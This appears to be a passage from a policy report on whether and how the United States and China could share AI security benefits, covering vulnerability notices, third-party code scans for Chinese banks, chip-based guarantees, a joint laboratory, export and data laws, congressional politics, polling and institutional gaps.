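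A flaw notice is a private warning about a software flaw, sent before a repair exists. If an American team finds a flaw in a Chinese company's database program and tells the company, rules in force since 2021 require the company to report it to China's industry ministry within two days, Mosk explains. The ministry may therefore know about the flaw while foreign users of the program are still unprotected. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of a flaw to an overseas organisation other than the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher could warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but could not warn an American bank.

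Those rules allow a modest exchange in which each side reports flaws only to the product's maker. Something similar has happened without anyone negotiating it. Independent researchers who used to look for flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, often for a bounty, faced competition from Mythos and moved to other companies' code. Mosk found that more of them were credited with finding flaws in Chinese products after the launch. This seems to have done Chinese customers some good.

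Neither repairs nor notices help much with the 40 flaws in the bank's own code, because someone has to read that code with a good model. ChinaTalk's *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* argues that running such models on one's own systems should become standard practice for companies. A third party, such as a security firm in Singapore, could do it for a bank that no American developer will serve. The bank would get its repairs, the model's American developer would be paid and perhaps told how many flaws were found, and a Chinese lab would get too few examples to train on.

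The bank and the operator each have an obvious way to cheat. The bank could submit code from an American router and ask for its flaws. The operator could guard against this by comparing submissions with public code and with digital fingerprints of American companies' private code, which the companies would supply. The operator, in turn, could pass the flaws it finds in the bank's code to American intelligence. Choosing a firm with many Chinese customers to lose would reduce this risk, but it would also make the Americans more nervous about the firm.

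Where to run the scan is a harder problem. If the model stays in America, the bank's code has to be sent there. If the code stays in Singapore, Anthropic has to send its weights to Singapore and trust the firm to protect them from Chinese spies. Using a third party in a friendlier country doesn't solve this problem.

Monitored use gives the bank more help but carries more risk for both sides. The bank's programmers could question the model every day and check each new piece of software before using it, but they could also pass the answers to a Chinese lab for training. To catch this, the model's owner would keep a record of every question and answer. That monitoring would reassure Washington but alarm Beijing, because the record would reveal the bank's weaknesses and be stored on an American computer.

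Of the six, the third-party scan looks like the best trade-off for a handful of important banks. It fixes flaws that repairs and notices cannot reach, without giving China the model. But it is much harder to arrange than either repairs or notices.

### Could the chips enforce the rules?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a technology that might remove the choice between sending the code and sending the model. Each AI chip would have a security processor in a tamper-resistant case, which would block any computation that broke agreed rules. An American company could send a locked copy of its model to chips inside the Chinese bank. The bank could use the model privately, nobody could extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the company could not take the model back.

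In theory, this design solves almost all of these problems. The bank's code stays at home, and the bank need not fear that someone will switch the model off. The design also addresses the suspicion that ended Pakistan's interest in American weapon locks. Each side would build its own security processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results, which would expose a hidden trick in either one. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable, perhaps 10 per cent of the chip's price instead of 5.

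Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone has tampered with *n* chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 chips that is 63 per cent, which would deter a government planning to train a forbidden model on a large scale. But a thief needs to tamper with only one chip to get the weights out, and the chance of catching that chip is 0.1 per cent. Other checks would improve those odds, but sampling is a poor defence against theft of the weights, which is the most important kind of theft here.

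The processor also could not reliably tell defence from attack. It can check which model is running and how much computing it does, but it cannot determine whether the code being examined belongs to the bank or to a hospital in Ohio, or how someone will use the answer. Aarne and Petrie accept that misuse often depends on that use. The technology is also not ready. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop, by which time both countries will have models far more capable than Mythos.

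### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib would share much more. In April 2025 they proposed that the American and Chinese governments merge a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The new lab, "OpenSeek", would have the best researchers from both countries and more computing power than anyone else. It would build one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The governments would split the computing power for running these models roughly equally, since a model is not much use to a country that can run only a few copies.

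They chose a joint laboratory because a country that promised to share its best model could secretly keep a better one. If that lab is the best in the world, they argue, both countries know they are at the frontier because both have its models.

This answer works only if each country can be sure that the joint lab really is the best. Each government would have to rule out a secret lab in the other country. Such a lab would have a great advantage, because researchers could bring home everything OpenSeek discovered and add a little more. The original doubt therefore remains, but it is somewhat smaller, because a rival lab would need an enormous number of chips, which are harder to hide than a file of weights, and both governments would already have put most of their money into OpenSeek. Ruling out a secret lab would still take inspections that neither country now allows.

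Other proposals try to keep an international laboratory ahead by legally barring everyone else from training models above a certain size. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review several in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. One sets the limit at 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. Governments would still have to catch anyone who broke the rule, and Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international lab from the limits they recommend.

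The equal split of computing power would be the hardest part of the proposal for Washington to accept. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. If the two sides pooled and split this, the Americans would give up nearly half of what they have, and the Chinese would have more than eight times as much as before. Supporters of the chip controls would almost certainly reject that. The proposal has also become harder to defend because American agencies now accuse DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's models.

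Still, Goldstein and Salib address a fear that scans and repairs do not. If one country were about to gain a permanent military advantage, secure banks would not reassure the other much. Their plan would at least give both countries the same thing at the same time. It makes sense if both governments fear the race more than they fear each other, but by late 2026 neither seemed to.

### Sharing as a reward for joining an agreement

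*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could spread the gains from AI by sharing resources such as computing power, access to models, or money. Much of the paper concerns poorer countries, but it also considers sharing as an inducement, with access given only to countries that follow agreed safety rules.

China is an awkward candidate for this kind of sharing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt together and attract other countries with access to AI infrastructure, so China would be one of the countries offering that access. They admit that the United States would lose its lead under this plan. To get China to join a narrower agreement, Washington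 would have to offer something China lacks, which mostly means chips and the best models.

An inducement also has to be ongoing. Once China had a model's weights, it could break the agreement the next day and lose nothing. A scan of its main banks every three months would give it a reason to keep complying, because the Americans could stop after any quarter. The options that reveal the least are therefore the best rewards in this respect.

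Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, and Chinese officials are unlikely to want their banks' safety to depend on how China behaves in an unrelated dispute. The United States could make its promise to keep sharing more believable by leaving something valuable with a third country. Patell and Guest discuss a version in which the United States would keep some of its AI chips abroad, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. They describe the idea as speculative and far outside what the US government would consider today.

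A worse problem with using protection as a reward is that stopping the scans would also hurt the United States if insecure Chinese banks endanger Americans, which was the first reason for helping them. Chinese negotiators could realize this and might not take the threat seriously. A better reward would be something the United States could withhold without hurting itself, such as ordinary commercial use of models too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic currently denies this to every Chinese-controlled company. Chinese labs might copy those models' skills, but by American accounts they are already doing so.

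## What domestic law and politics allow in each country

Anthropic could drop its ban on Chinese customers without government approval, but most other ways of sharing require it. If a firm in Singapore wanted to scan a Chinese bank's software with an American model, it would have to consider both American export law and Chinese data law. Neither the United States nor China bans cooperation on AI safety as such, but both have broad security laws that leave much to officials, who are more likely to get into trouble for approving an exchange than for refusing one.

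### What the law forbids

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law generally treats this as an export to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has asylum. Lawyers call it a "deemed export". A deliberate violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

US export controls leave much safety work unrestricted. They don't cover published material or basic research that scientists intend to publish. The rules on hacking tools, in force since 2022, make an exception for reporting a software flaw to the people responsible for the software, so an American can normally warn a Chinese company. Sending an unpublished safety test to an ordinary Chinese university would often need no licence either, but sending it to anyone on the US government's list of restricted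 buyers would require one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the list includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the few Chinese institutes with real skill in evaluating models.

The law is least settled on access to a model. No standing rule controls model weights, but the June order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly the Commerce Department can impose a restriction. A company that has spent a year arranging a scan for a Chinese bank could therefore lose permission within hours.

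China's Export Control Law of 2020 also counts giving a controlled item to a foreigner as an export. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires special controls on "important data" that leaves the country. A large bank would probably need a government security assessment before it sent its code to Singapore. The same law forbids anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without approval. If an AI agent attacked an American hospital from a Chinese data centre, the centre would need Beijing's permission to give the FBI its records.

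China's counter-espionage law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" without defining the phrase. A Chinese scientist with unpublished results on how a model fails may not know whether showing them to an American is legal. American engineers face some of the same uncertainty. They can ask the Commerce Department for a ruling and appeal it within the department, but usually cannot challenge it in court.

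### The Wolf Amendment

Congress has already banned most cooperation with China in space. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in the annual spending law, has barred NASA from spending money on working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can make an exception if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of transferring technology or data that matters to American security. It must also certify that it will not knowingly deal with officials implicated in human rights abuses.

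In 2023 NASA used the exception to let researchers it funds apply to study rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back from the moon. But officials can read such a law more strictly than its author intended. In 2013 NASA staff turned away Chinese scientists who had applied to attend a conference on planets around other stars. Several American astronomers announced a boycott, Wolf wrote that his amendment did not require the exclusion, and NASA reversed its decision.

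The amendment may have kept some technology out of China, but it did not stop China from completing its own space station in 2022. It also deprived NASA of some of the routine contact that helps each side learn how the other works.

The ban also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the office took part in talks with Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department said Congress could not prevent the president from conducting diplomacy through officials of his choice. Congress's auditors, however, found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. Asia Society suggests including the office's present director, Michael Kratsios, on an American team for the AI talks, so the same legal dispute could arise again.

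Congress could easily extend the Wolf Amendment to AI. The spending law that contains the amendment also funds the Commerce Department, including CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Adding CAISI to the amendment would stop the government's best model testers from working with China. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader bill that would forbid Americans to do AI research with Chinese organisations.

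### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress meets in January. The law firm Akin explains in *A Political Shakeup* (2026) that Democrats will control committees and have much more influence over spending bills, but will still need 60 votes in the Senate for most laws. Overriding a Trump veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. A short ban inside a must-pass spending bill is therefore more likely to become law than a comprehensive AI bill.

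Both parties in the US Congress seem inclined to tighten the rules on China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the MATCH Act. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the act as an attempt to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. In January 2026 the same committee approved a bill to let Congress block sales of advanced chips, much as it can block large arms sales. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

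*Washington's China tech race meets reality* (Global Times, 2026) quotes an Iowa Senate debate in which the Republican said the United States must not let China "win" the AI race and the Democrat agreed that it should "not cede ground". The newspaper expects Congress to try to write restrictions into law while the White House looks for room to bargain. The two parties could also press together for tighter chip controls, according to the newsletter Trade War. Gao Zihao, a Chinese commentator summarised in Zhou's *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?* (2026), predicts a return to systematic containment through legislation, alongside a limited security dialogue.

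In The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026), Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao doubts that Beijing will see Trump's midterm defeat as a simple victory. He says a weaker president might want agreements more but would face greater pressure to look tough and would find it harder to carry them out. Gorbachev had a similar reason to doubt Reagan's promise of a missile shield, because a later Congress would have had to pay for it.

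*Tech backlash and diplomacy*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, suggests that Congress could also make the White House open AI safety talks with China, by attaching conditions to federal money or using a defence bill. But Congress is much better placed to prevent cooperation than to start it, because the Justice Department's 2011 argument about diplomacy would also apply to an order to hold talks, and a president who didn't want them could send officials with nothing to offer.

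### What American voters would accept

Voters are more open to working with China than this suggests, though their answers depend on the question. A YouGov poll for two non-profits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media, found strong support for joint work on AI risks, including from about three-quarters of Republicans, according to China Review News Agency. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* gives a similar result from a poll of Republicans by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a larger survey by Change Research. Two more polls come from the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, one in its own *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) and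 the other in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

| Poll | Sample | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Work with China to reduce AI risks, or win the AI race as soon as possible | 85% for working with China |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026 | Republican voters | Trump negotiating a set of AI rules directly with China | 77% in favour |
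| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | Keep powerful AI from adversaries, or speed up innovation | Two-thirds for the first, 21% for the second |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China | 63% in favour, 14% against |

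These answers are compatible, since a voter can want the two governments to reduce the danger together and still object to giving China a powerful model. None of the questions covers cases in between, such as repairing a Chinese bank's software without giving the bank the model.

The 85 per cent figure probably overstates support, because the question sets cooperation against a reckless-sounding race and mentions no cost. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans were split when a Politico poll asked about slowing down and potentially falling behind. Change Research mentioned a cost and still found majority support for strict rules, but its question was about regulating American companies, not helping Chinese ones. In March 2025, Change Research also found majority support for slowing China's AI development, which is close to what critics in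 Beijing call containment.

In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A politician who defended a warning system could probably survive the next election, but one who defended giving China access to Mythos would be at greater risk of losing.

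### Self-reliance, and who speaks for Beijing

Chinese leaders do not have to win such an election, but they have their own reasons to refuse American help. They want China to depend less on foreign technology, and Fudan University reports that Chinese products made up more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in the domestic market in 2025. The university also says China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable or insecure. The requirement that American laboratories test H200 chips bound for China raised fears of tampering. Officials who fear tampered chips are unlikely to want a state bank to rely on a model in an American data centre.

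American officials reason similarly about what they sell. After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead, although the president had approved the sale of some chips.

It is often hard to tell whether a Chinese scholar is speaking for the state. Asia Society says the foreign ministry lacks the technical staff to judge the risks of particular models and relies heavily on outside experts. One of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, also chairs a national committee on AI governance. Such a scholar may shape the ministry's position but cannot make promises for it. His remarks at a Track 2 meeting are therefore good evidence of what officials are considering, but not of what they have decided. This is probably how to read the request for Mythos in Singapore. Former American officials at these meetings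 cannot commit their government either.

The two sides easily misread each other's experts. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it, which American officials hear as a request for technology. When American labs let their government test models before release, Chinese officials see the companies becoming part of the national security state.

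### When the presidents agree and the officials cannot deliver

Asia Society thinks mistrust is only part of the problem. It also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can test a frontier model are not the people who make policy.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab and a few other institutes |
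| Judge threats to national security | The National Security Agency and other security agencies | The ministries of state security and public security, and the army |
| Control what companies release | No agency has a standing power to do so | The Cyberspace Administration, mainly through its registration system |
| Look after industry | The Commerce Department | The planning agency and the industry ministry |
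| Lead the talks | The Treasury | Vice-premier He Lifeng, with the commerce and foreign ministries |

Suppose Trump and Xi agreed in Miami to exchange methods of testing whether a model can attack a power grid. CAISI has the expertise but no authority to negotiate. It would also need permission from the security agencies, because a June 2026 executive order makes the government's own measure of dangerous cyber capability classified. So Bessent might not be able to tell He Lifeng how capable a model must be before Washington considers it dangerous.

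He Lifeng could accept what the Americans sent, but he would need an organization to use it. The obvious choice is Shanghai AI Lab, but it has no power over companies and builds its own models. The Cyberspace Administration could require companies to run the tests, but it answers to a different senior leader, Cai Qi, and much of its work is controlling information. The Ministry of State Security might then object to sending any Chinese methods back. These obstacles could stall the exchange even if no one opposed cooperation.

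China has tried to fill part of the gap with an association of existing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association does not test models, although some of its members do. CAISI, unlike the association, is a government agency, but its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has tried to make his own office the lead agency for frontier models, and the National Security Agency also wants a major role, so Chinese officials would have several possible American counterparts.

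Asia Society also blames the lack of technical staff for the collapse of the Geneva talks after 2024. That seems doubtful, because the American delegation did include technical experts. Jake Sullivan's explanation, that Trump's team was not very interested, is simpler. Official contact resumed in 2026 once Trump wanted it, before either government had fixed its shortage of technical staff. Weak institutions better explain why the two governments have done so little since then. They are also a bigger obstacle to exchanging tests, which requires experts with permission to talk, than to sending a warning, which requires a phone and someone senior to answer it.

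Officials can sometimes separate a useful method from a secret, as they have with nuclear risks. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models in top-secret conditions since 2024 and worked with the company on a filter that recognises dangerous questions about nuclear technology. The two are sharing the filter's method with other American developers. A version for Chinese developers would still need approval, but the American and Chinese governments both want to keep dangerous nuclear knowledge from terrorists.

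### Why some former officials want to talk

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that AI talks with China were a matter of "self-preservation" because they show Americans where China is going with AI and what has gone wrong there. She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

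This argument is useful in Washington because it does not require trust in China, but it is likely to backfire if Beijing hears it. A Chinese security official who read Chu's remarks would have a reason to send only diplomats who knew nothing useful. Both sides will learn from any conversation, and a scheme that depends on one side learning more than the other will probably not last.

Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, wants American negotiators to keep their expectations modest and tied to national interests. One reason for that caution, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that Washington came to believe earlier deals, on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cyber-espionage, had left American companies worse off. Some national security professionals are nevertheless uneasy about the AI race. In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's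 *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had already reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership.

Fudan University supports dialogue but calls chips the most easily checked test of both governments' sincerity. Chinese supporters of engagement therefore have a harder case to make whenever Washington tightens chip controls, as it did in November.

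### Testing the usual conditions

People who favour cooperation often say that it will become possible once some condition is met. Five come up repeatedly.

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Met on paper for incident alerts, but not for chips or access to models |
| Separation from trade | Not met |
| A shared incident | Partly met, since Mythos alarmed both governments but harmed neither |
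| Hosting by a third party | Not met |
| Near parity in capability | Not met, with China six to nine months behind |

A country doesn't need reciprocity when it benefits from sharing anyway, as the Americans did when they described their weapon locks. Limits on AI development depend much more on reciprocity, because a country that accepts a limit alone may fall behind.

Separating AI from trade may be a mistake for now. Asia Society traces Bessent's role in the AI talks to the authority Trump gave him over trade, and notes that He Lifeng still has influence in the planning agency. The trade negotiations therefore gave the AI dialogue two officials who can reach their presidents. The Geneva talks were not part of a trade negotiation, and nobody with enough power kept them going. But the current dialogue may suffer if the tariff truce ends on 10 January. It would be safer to let trade officials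 set up the alert channel and then give it its own permanent staff.

A frightening incident can bring governments into talks without making them share. Alarm over Mythos helped restart the talks, but fear of its misuse led Washington to shut out every foreigner in June. An accident that damaged both countries might have a stronger effect, but only if neither suspected the other of causing it.

Nobody seems to have tried third-party hosting for a Chinese bank. A neutral location makes the arrangement look fairer, but the American and Chinese governments could each still veto it. The operator in Singapore would probably need an American licence for its chips, and the model's owner would have no assurance that Washington would keep allowing access. The bank would need Chinese approval to send its code.

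Bessent rejects the idea that talks need parity. He says the United States can discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead is why China is interested. The 2026 talks are consistent with that, though fear of Mythos may explain them as well. The Soviet refusal of a missile freeze in 1964 suggests that a country is less willing to accept binding limits while it is behind. Parity makes it politically easier to share a capability, but mainly because the capability is then less valuable to the recipient. Once Chinese models are as good as Mythos, an American who offers Mythos to a Chinese bank transfers very little, and the bank has little reason to accept.

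The legal obstacles would be easier to reduce than the gap in capability. Washington could publish a rule listing which defensive services for civilian Chinese organisations need no licence, and promise notice before withdrawing it, except in an emergency. Beijing could create a quick approval process for code that a bank sends abroad for repair, and guarantee that security agencies would not take the resulting list of flaws. American officials would doubt that guarantee, and Chinese officials would doubt a promise that American intelligence would never see the code. A first trial should therefore use software that neither government would much mind the other reading.
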